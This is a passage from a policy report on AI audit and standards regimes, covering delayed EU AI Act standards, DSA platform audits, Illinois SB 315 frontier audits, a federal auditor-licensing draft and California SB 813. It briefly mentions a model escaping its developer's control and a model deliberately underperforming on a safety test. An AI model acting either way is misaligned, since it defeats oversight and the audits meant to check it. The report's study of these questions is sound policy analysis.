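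Under the Act, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies decline a request, deliver late, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. A provider that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity. However, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), if a standard is late because it is technically complex, the Commission should take that into account before writing common specifications.

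The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It had practical reasons to hold back, since its officials would have faced the same technical problems as JTC 21 with fewer experts. But its reluctance meant there was little threat of the Commission taking over JTC 21's work.

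The EU instead postponed the high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament and Council adopted as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its second recital gives the delayed standards as a reason for the change. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the requirements would have started to apply.

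Providers of systems for the eight sensitive areas now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For AI in regulated products, the deadline is August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only gained the EU time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline doesn't change. Even someone who supports the requirements might worry about the precedent, because standards bodies and companies have now seen a delay in the standards postpone the law.

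By early December 2026, the process had produced one usable standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports its approval in June, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces its publication at the end of July. The Commission's decision to cite it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers can therefore rely on a standard for organising their work, but not yet on one for accuracy, robustness or the suitability of training data.

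The logging standard entered public enquiry in May 2026. Its working title in October 2025 also included transparency and human oversight, but by May only logging remained in the title.

EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the logging standard would be ready in spring 2027, and any standard that enters enquiry after mid-December 2026 would miss the new deadline. This estimate is rough because the exceptional measures could shorten the process, but it suggests that the 16-month extension leaves little spare time.

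### Private drafters and public law

The constitutional objection to this process is that private bodies end up making law. Since its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice has held that European institutions may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, not wide discretion. Harmonised standards avoided this problem for a long time because they were voluntary and looked like technical advice.

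*James Elliott Construction* (2016) weakened that view. An Irish builder sued its supplier after crushed stone laid under a Dublin youth centre, which contained pyrite, swelled and damaged the floors. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the latter could interpret a text written by a private organisation. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it. The Court relied on the Commission's control over the process, and the Commission accepts that the ruling obliges it to monitor the drafting in detail.

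In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of four harmonised standards, three on the safety of toys and one on the release of nickel from objects such as jewellery. The Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled against the Commission because people have an overriding interest in being able to read standards that are part of the law.

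The argument is stronger for AI than for nickel. Laboratories can measure how much nickel an earring releases, and dermatologists can estimate how much causes a rash, but a committee that decides how large a racial gap in hiring recommendations is acceptable is making a decision about rights, which it can't base on measurement alone.

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman. It argued that if standards are law, the principles of openness and accountability must also apply to how they are made. It wanted the Commission to publish, among other things, the minutes and working documents of the technical committees.

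The Commission replied that it keeps control before, during and after drafting. It decides what to request, and seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without voting or drafting. It reviews each standard before citing it. Afterwards, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the reference. The Commission also argued that *Public.Resource.Org* does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect and so is not yet law, and that it must refuse access to them to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

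The Commission's verdict on ISO/IEC 42001 shows that its power to reject a standard is more than a formality. But the Commission says that, provided a standard was properly made and fits the law, it is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance". This limit works well when the substance is laboratory methods, but less well when it is a choice such as whether to pool different jobs. The Commission can refuse a standard that settles such a choice badly, but it cannot rewrite it, and a refusal would have added months to a process that was already late.

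The argument about access is legally coherent but rather unsatisfying, because outsiders gain a right to read the standard only after it has become hard to change. They have a real opportunity to comment during the public enquiry, but without minutes they cannot find out which options the committee rejected, or why.

The draft of EN 18286 partly avoids the objection by leaving the provider to decide how much discrimination is acceptable, but a provider has a weaker claim to decide this than a committee does. The question will arise more directly in the bias and dataset standards. JTC 21 will be deciding it if those standards set limits, whereas each provider will decide for itself if they require only a method.

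The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The file accompanying the European Commission's reply (2026) gives the outcome as no maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho still wanted the process to be more open.

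## What happens when a law requires an audit before a standard exists?

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements because the technical standards were late. But its Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, and that duty took effect before there was a standard for such audits. Platforms and auditors had to work out many of the tests themselves. Illinois has now put developers of frontier AI in a similar position, with less guidance.

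### Platform audits under the DSA

The audit rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, TikTok and Google Search. Article 37 requires each company to pay for an audit at least once a year to check whether it meets its obligations under the Act. Several of these obligations concern recommender algorithms, which choose what each user sees. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer at least one version that does not profile the user. It must also assess whether the algorithm adds to "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to elections, and reduce those risks.

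Article 37 is fairly specific about the auditor. The auditor may not take a fee that depends on the result, audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or have recently sold it other services on the same matters. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The audit report gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the company has a month to set out how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations.

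The European Commission added some procedural rules in a delegated regulation published in February 2024. Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", the level that financial auditors aim for. They draw a separate conclusion on each obligation, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

Neither text sets many specific thresholds for compliance. The DSA requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, but it does not specify a number of hours or how much a measure must reduce a risk. The platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor decides whether they are good enough. An auditor can check quite objectively whether a platform offers a feed without profiling, but it is much harder to judge whether a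 change to the algorithm protects teenagers effectively.

Platforms published the first round of reports in November 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and the consultancy FTI audited X. Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a young company that specialises in AI. Some conclusions were positive and others negative. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, which left readers without an independent view where compliance was most in doubt. The overall opinions are also hard to compare, because a platform could get a negative one for either a dangerous recommender or a minor reporting failure.

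EY set its own numerical benchmark. It treated an obligation as unmet if the platform's controls failed for more than 5% of the period or produced errors in more than 5% of cases, though it could also count serious deviations that these percentages did not capture. A platform that mishandled 40,000 of a million reports would pass under this benchmark but fail under an equally defensible limit of 2%.

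The large accounting firms generally worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than financial accounts. ISAE 3000 covers how to plan the work, gather evidence and document judgements, but it does not supply the criteria to audit against.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois Senate passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, by 52 to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to the law firm Akerman. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar audit requirement, but NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

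The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, together with their affiliates. The Act addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

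From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including safeguards, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The Act does not set these thresholds.

The developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The audit covers the section of the Act that requires the framework and a published report with each new model, and that bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover the sections on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The Act sets no audit period and no deadline for finishing, so an auditor could choose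 to examine a full year under the framework, but then could not report before 2029.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The Act does not explicitly give the auditor access to staff or to the models.

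In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also disclose the methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

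A developer that has no audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue, whereas the DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be $30 million. An unfavourable audit carries no penalty in itself, but developers have a reason to prefer a lenient auditor, because a report that lists broken promises would give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit.

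### Eight days of redrafting

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May by the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, required audits but said very little about them. Two days later, Senate Republican leader John Curran complained in committee that it would not stop a next-door neighbour from serving as the auditor. Edly-Allen filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) on 19 May, and its audit terms became law.

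| | 11 May | 19 May, and the signed Act |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| How to audit | "Consistent with best practices" | Consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Who may audit | An independent third party | Also needs demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer |
| What the auditor reports | Any instance of noncompliance it identifies | Substantial compliance, and material deviations |
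| What regulators may see on request | The report, with only the redactions that federal law requires | The report, with the same kinds of redaction as the public version |
| Federal rules that can replace the Act | Need not include audits | Must include equivalent or stricter audits |

Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* attributes the changes to requests or recommendations from the emergency management agency, the non-profit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not match them to particular changes. The second version of the bill is much stricter about the auditor but more lenient about what the audit reports, since an auditor can now leave out violations it considers immaterial. Regulators may also have to work from a report that omits the trade secrets that would explain a deviation.

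### Who decides what is generally accepted?

The Act does not define "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" or name a body that could. The emergency management agency runs the reporting system and collects fees, but the Act gives it no express power to write audit standards. NYU Stern suggests the agency could issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

Like the SEC in 1941, Illinois has required "generally accepted" standards before anyone has defined them. But the SEC dealt with one organised profession, and could write the rules itself if the profession failed to. Possible auditors of a frontier developer include accountants, security auditors and AI research groups, and the Illinois Act does not specify whose acceptance counts.

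Accountants could reasonably argue that the phrase refers to their existing rules for assurance work, such as ISAE 3000. This is probably the easiest way to give the phrase some meaning, and it would ensure that auditors plan properly and keep evidence. But it would not help an auditor decide how to test a safeguard against biological weapons.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make such a weapon. A cautious accountant might confirm that each test report exists and that the right executive signed it. A research group might rerun part of the test and look for signs that the model did badly on purpose. Both could claim to follow best practices, but only the research group could discover that the test results were invalid.

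The word "material" is just as open to interpretation. If the developer releases 20 models and skips the test for one, it has broken its promise in exactly 5% of cases, which does not exceed the limit EY used for platforms. An error rate makes some sense for a million similar reports of illegal content, but little for 20 models, when the untested one could be the most dangerous. A sensible auditor would call the omission material, but would be relying on judgement rather than on anything in the Act.

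The Act also requires the auditor to follow generally accepted standards, but it penalises only the developer. If the attorney general thought an audit was inadequate and sued, the suit would probably be against the developer, for not having had the audit the Act requires. A court would then have to decide what "generally accepted standards" means.

### The objection that no standards exist

Trade associations' main argument against the bill was that no audit standard existed. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". The Consumer Technology Association told Edly-Allen that there were too few qualified auditors and no consensus on the standards they should follow. TechNet objected that private auditors would make highly subjective decisions about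 safety.

NetChoice weakened its case by also attacking a ban on models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and rules about children's emotional distress, neither of which is in the enacted law. Its claim that compliance is impossible is overstated. General assurance standards exist, the developer's own framework supplies many of the criteria for an audit, and an auditor could adopt the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels today. But the associations are right that there is no widely accepted method for auditing frontier safety and that the Act creates no process for producing one.

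In June, CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) asked the governor to have the state study the matter first. CCIA, which represents computer and communications companies, pointed to Virginia and Connecticut. Virginia has directed a state department to find out whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether an agency could license and oversee independent verifiers. A study is cheap and might prevent a bad standard. However, the state would be studying a market in which few companies have to buy an audit, so it could easily find too few auditors and recommend more waiting.

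NYU Stern expects the mandate itself to solve the problem by being a "catalyst" for auditing expertise and methods. Developers required to have an audit will pay for one, which gives auditors a reason to train staff and develop methods. Customers and regulators can then compare the results. NYU Stern adds that the delay until 2028 leaves enough time to prepare.

Experience elsewhere supports part of this argument. Mandates seem to produce auditors more reliably than they produce agreement among them. The DSA quickly drew large accounting firms into auditing platforms, and New York City's hiring law created work for bias auditors. But New York's auditors still disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and EY had to choose its own error limit. The timetable is also tight. Developers and auditors have about 18 months between the signing and the start of the audit duty, less than half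 the time that ISO/IEC 42001 took. A private group could move faster, as AIUC did, but it might find it harder to show that its standard was "generally accepted".

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in support of the bill. Both would have to comply with it, so their support is decent evidence against the claim that nobody could. But they also stood to gain from it. OpenAI said it wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models, and both companies already had safety frameworks, so the law would cost them less than it would cost a competitor without one. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement". The revenue threshold currently exempts small companies, but the network's director, Jeremy Kudon, told Capitol News Illinois that $500 million would soon be ordinary revenue for an AI company.

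### Following a plan and having a good one

The Illinois Act requires an auditor to check whether a developer follows its framework, but does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", which is more than the Act requires.

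A developer might promise to have outside experts test every model for dangerous biological knowledge and miss one model in ten, while a rival promises only to "consider" outside testing, considers it, and never does any. An auditor checking each company against its own promise would report a deviation at the more careful developer and none at its rival. NYU Stern found such wording in published frameworks, including a statement that a company "may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find that the company had broken that commitment, because it would be met whether or not the company sought any input.

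The penalties give developers another reason to avoid firm promises, because they can be fined for breaking them. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Public criticism may discourage this, and a company can't leave out any of the ten required subjects, such as cybersecurity. But the law only requires a company to describe its approach to each subject, so the approach can still be weak.

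The ban on misleading statements might let auditors look beyond whether a developer followed its own framework, because the ban is in the section they audit and covers what the developer claims about catastrophic risk. If a company says its model cannot help with biological weapons, and the auditor finds internal tests showing that it can, the auditor could report a violation even if the company followed its framework perfectly. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it does not help when a company admits a risk and does little about it.

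NYU Stern defends the narrower audit by arguing that safety benchmarks remain contested. This is a fair reason to start with compliance, on which auditors can agree more easily. The DSA does require auditors to judge whether platforms' measures are effective, and its audits have had to rely heavily on benchmarks from the platforms and auditors.

Anthropic has asked for more than Illinois requires. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on state-written audit standards, describes how the company's position changed. In 2024 Anthropic wanted industry, government and academics to try out a testing regime first, because the right standards were not obvious. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. In a framework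 published alongside an essay by Amodei, Anthropic proposed that evaluators also say whether they disagree with the developer's estimate of the risk.

### A federal licence for auditors

A month before Pritzker signed the Illinois law, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, in charge of audit standards. CAISI would license auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), set minimum requirements for audits and revoke the licences of IVOs that failed. Trahan (2026) defends using private organisations, arguing that they are more agile than a federal regulator.

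CAISI would leave part of the standard to applicants for a licence, who would each propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The centre's director would have to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate. Two licensed IVOs could therefore use different tests, and developers could choose between them, which could lead IVOs to compete by being lenient. The director could limit this, because the draft requires the centre to revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, or if its methods become obsolete.

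The audits would cover adequacy as well as compliance. An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. One way to write this is

$$\sum_i p_i b_i > \sum_j q_j c_j$$

where $b_i$ is a benefit with probability $p_i$ and $c_j$ is the harm from a catastrophe with probability $q_j$. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $50 billion, and the only catastrophe it could cause would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of the catastrophe is below 5%. An auditor who estimates 2% would approve the safeguards, and one who estimates 10% would reject them. (The figures are invented.) The draft thus supplies the criterion that Illinois lacks, but nobody can yet measure its terms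 with much precision. It also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people at risk get few of the benefits.

In most other respects the draft is stricter than the Illinois law. Audits would take place every six months, and the auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. Any material limit on that access would have to appear in the report. A developer that failed to hire an IVO could owe up to $1 million for each day of delay. But audit reports would go to CAISI, would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests and would not have to be published, so the public would learn less about the findings than in Illinois.

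The draft would also protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But financial auditors follow their standards partly because investors can sue them, and under this protection an IVO would mainly risk losing its licence.

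Developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of enactment, so CAISI would have less than a year to write the rules and license the first auditors. The audit requirement would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, so there would be time for only about four rounds of audits.

The draft's prospects are uncertain. According to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors wanted feedback before introducing a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some conservatives dislike the draft because it would override state laws on AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes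 the Republican Chip Roy calling federal pre-emption a "non-starter".

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the larger draft. It keeps independent audits and, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), would set uniform national standards for them. As of mid-September, none of the 11 bills in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, developers would have to prepare for Illinois's audits without knowing whether a later federal law will replace them.

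## How did objections change California's plan for state-written audit standards?

Illinois made AI audits compulsory before anyone had agreed on how to do them, whereas California's SB 813 originally called for a public commission to write standards for voluntary audits. State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, removed the commission on 24 August 2026, sixteen days before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill. Under the final law, a state agency sets criteria for designating expert auditors, and the auditors propose their own tests.

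| Version | Who would write the test | What a developer would gain | Documented reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers | A defence against most injury claims | |
| May 2025 | Private certifiers | A presumption that it took reasonable care | Concerns of a Senate committee and of opponents |
| January 2026 (passed the Senate) | Private certifiers, now called IVOs | A certificate | None |
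| June 2026 | A seven-member state commission | A favourable audit, at one of two levels | None |
| July 2026 | The commission | The audit would also count as evidence in court | Encode's request that the Legislature appoint some members, and unnamed "stakeholder feedback" |
| 24 August 2026 | Each IVO | As in July | None |
| 9 September 2026 (signed) | Each IVO | As in July | None |

### Protection from lawsuits

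In March 2025, McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, an unrelated bill, with a proposal for certifying AI models and applications. The Attorney General would designate private certifiers, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Each would write its own plan for judging the risks of AI models and applications, and would certify the ones that met its requirements. The Attorney General could accept or reject a plan but not change it.

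The reward for certification was an "affirmative defence" against claims that the model had injured somebody or damaged property. Such a defence defeats a claim even if the plaintiff's account is true. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity" and gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

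Fathom, the policy group that sponsored the bill, expects certification to start a "race to the top", because careful companies could prove to customers that they are careful. The committee feared a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers could lower their standards to attract business. Fathom had a stake in the question, since it had told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations with the expertise to become certifiers.

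Consumer lawyers and technology companies both opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company can already tell a court that it followed good standards. If the certifiers' standards turned out to be poor, they wrote, "harmed California consumers should not be stripped of their rights". A coalition of consumer and children's groups asked McNerney to delete the protection. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that industry would have too little say in the certifiers' work, and TechNet wanted California to rely on ISO and ANSI instead.

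McNerney compromised on amendments that, according to the committee's analysis, responded to the concerns it had set out. The amendments replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could overcome with contrary evidence. The pedestrian's family could then have sued the car company as usual. They could also have won against the developer if, say, its emails showed it knew the software missed pedestrians at night. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, but it stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that May.

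When McNerney revived the bill in January 2026, the presumption was gone. Opponents had asked for its removal, and fiscal analysts had warned that the presumption could add to the courts' costs, but the analyses don't give the reason it was removed. A state commission replaced the Attorney General, whose office the Chamber had argued was the wrong body to judge technical plans. McNerney renamed the certifiers IVOs, the term the federal draft also uses, but each would still write its own test and its own definition of acceptable risk. In the Senate floor analysis, TechNet objects that this version "lacks clear incentives". The objection was fair, because the presumption's legal protection had been the main incentive. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

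### A commission that would write the standards

In June 2026 McNerney gave the commission itself the job of writing two kinds of standards. Auditors would use "minimum compliance standards" to check whether an AI system satisfied state law. "Advanced safety standards" would identify systems that went well beyond the legal minimum, and only specially qualified auditors, the IVOs, would apply them. Outside experts could submit advanced standards for the commission to evaluate.

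The commission was to start with uses of AI that state law already covers, such as hiring. The July version required "objective and clearly defined criteria", so to write a standard for the CV tool, the commission would probably have had to decide whether an auditor may pool warehouse workers with analysts. New York City's department never settled that question, and the draft European standard on quality management leaves it to the vendor.

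The June version also gave two of the commission's seven seats to businesses that develop or use AI, whereas the January version had barred commissioners from working for an AI company or owning shares in one. TechNet and the Chamber may have influenced this change, but their earlier complaint was about the certifiers rather than the commission, and the analyses don't mention a connection.

The influence of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, is much easier to establish. The governor was to appoint five of the seven members. Encode asked that the Legislature appoint a meaningful share, so that "no single branch of government exercises undue influence". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that McNerney responded by giving the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each.

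The committee credits most of the other July changes to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders. One change reserved a seat for a practising accountant. Another defined minimum standards in terms of a system's "operational effectiveness" and the "design and implementation of internal controls", language close to that of SOC 2 reports. Accountants probably asked for these changes, although no accounting body appears among the bill's registered supporters or opponents.

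The Chamber was willing to drop its opposition if McNerney amended the bill further. It wrote that "no seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise" to judge standards for fields as different as healthcare and transport. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public notice, comments and court review. These were good objections, but McNerney could have met them without abolishing the commission. The committee suggested giving the commission more staff, or having specialist working groups draft each standard, and adopting the results through the normal procedure.

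### The commission disappears

In early August, analysts for the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, partly because the state would have to hire experts to turn working groups' suggestions into standards. The commission would also belong to an agency that had opened only on 1 July. The state's Department of Technology warned that the commission's standards could conflict with recommendations the department must make under California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The committee nevertheless passed the bill on 13 August with the commission intact. Eleven days later, McNerney removed the commission and both kinds of standards from the bill.

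The legislative analyses don't give a reason for the change. Among the known objectors, the Chamber had come closest to asking for it. It wanted California to follow international frameworks "rather than creating a parallel standards-development process". Cost and the overlap with the 2025 law are equally plausible reasons. The final list of opponents omits TechNet and the Chamber, which would be consistent with a deal with them. But the list of supporters also shrank, from about a dozen to Anthropic, Encode and Fathom, so both lists may include only those who wrote about the last version.

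In a letter dated 25 August, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the Business Software Alliance welcomed the removal of the commission and of the duty to develop standards. The association, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Workday, still opposed the bill because it considered even a state system for designating IVOs "premature". The letter is good evidence of who liked the change, but it could not have caused the change because it was dated a day later.

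Committees explained the amendments they had negotiated, so the record shows that Encode got the change it wanted and the consumer lawyers got part of theirs. McNerney's own amendments of January, June and 24 August 2026 decided who would write the standards, but the analyses describe only what those amendments did, not why McNerney made them. The evidence that objections changed the plan's details is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ended it.

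### What the law requires

By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Under the signed Act, an applicant must show that it is competent and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the IVO at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods.

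The Business Software Alliance objected that the bill didn't require applicants to have minimum experience or recognised accreditation, and set no criteria for judging whether their methods are sound. An amendment the next day required applicants to submit their qualifications, but the agency still has to decide which qualifications are sufficient. The agency could designate two IVOs that test the same model in incompatible ways, as could happen under the federal draft. Whether the CV tool's audit pools jobs or separates them would again depend on which auditor the vendor hires.

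The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria, and must report the groups' findings to the Legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An engineer from Google or OpenAI would have good reason to object to a standard built around the other company's methods, but both companies would benefit from an easy test. Workers and civil society would each have had a seat on the commission, but the law now only requires the agency to consult them, among other groups, "as appropriate".

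The last amendment, on 26 August, also narrowed the definition of a "covered AI audit" from checking whether a system met the minimum requirements of state law to checking the internal controls that a company needs to comply. Anthropic, writing in support, distinguished such audits from the work of IVOs, which it said can "technically assess advanced AI models themselves". The Act separates the two less clearly. It requires an IVO to be an "AI auditor", defined as someone who conducts covered audits, but another clause says that an IVO need not audit legal compliance to register. A research group that only tests models would want the agency to clarify this before applying.

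Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, cites the governor's office as saying that the law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, it also bars anyone who has not registered from offering or carrying out an AI audit. The coalition testified at hearings on both bills and supported SB 813. Registration is therefore mandatory for auditors, while designation as an IVO is a voluntary mark of expertise. A registry should make it easier to identify auditors and hold them to rules of conduct, but it does not by itself ensure that they use the same tests.

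### Audits as evidence

SB 813 does not require any company to have an audit or hire an IVO. Its only direct legal incentive applies in lawsuits over harm from AI, where a company's audit under a standard "identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer of the self-driving software could point to its audit, the pedestrian's family could argue that the audit was superficial, and the court would weigh both. The Consumer Attorneys had said in 2025 that companies could already make such arguments. Over eighteen months, the bill's protection for companies had been reduced from near-total immunity to something close to existing law.

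Removing the commission left a gap in the clause. The July version referred to standards "published" under the law, which the commission would have published. The current version refers to standards "identified" under the law but, as the Business Software Alliance pointed out, doesn't specify who identifies them or how. If the agency's report to the Legislature mentioned ISO/IEC 42001 as a useful standard, a developer could argue that the state had identified it and present its certificate in court, even though the certificate covers the company's management system and not the model that caused the harm.

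The clause also applies only to audits that took place. The association wanted the law to state that not having an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. The Act provides only that failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability, so a plaintiff could still try to ask why a developer never had an audit. The association fears that companies will buy audits defensively, which would make a voluntary audit "a de facto expectation". People who want more audits would see this as one of the law's main benefits.

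### Audit duties that earlier bills lost

The Assembly privacy committee traced several earlier attempts by California legislators to make audits compulsory. The most important was in a draft of SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. The draft required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety protocol. The auditor would have had access to the materials it reasonably needed, and the Attorney General would have received the results. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill passed. Illinois later enacted a similar law that requires audits.

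SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, also lost its audit requirement. The law requires operators to respond properly when users express suicidal thoughts, and an earlier draft would have had outside auditors check that they did. SB 503, on bias in healthcare AI, lost its audits while it was still before the Assembly. A draft of AB 1064, on chatbots for children, also included audits, but Newsom vetoed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doesn't give a separate reason for each removal. Some proposals were still alive in the summer of 2026, including two chatbot bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, under which the Attorney General would write professional standards for auditors. But in late August, the committee noted that the state had still not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

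### Is the argument circular?

The committee explained this record by saying that nobody had established who may audit AI, by what standards, and with what accountability. It relied on a 2025 letter in which the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade associations opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. The four groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and wrote that it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and resources. They argued that auditors should be certified professionals who follow clear standards and face consequences for misconduct.

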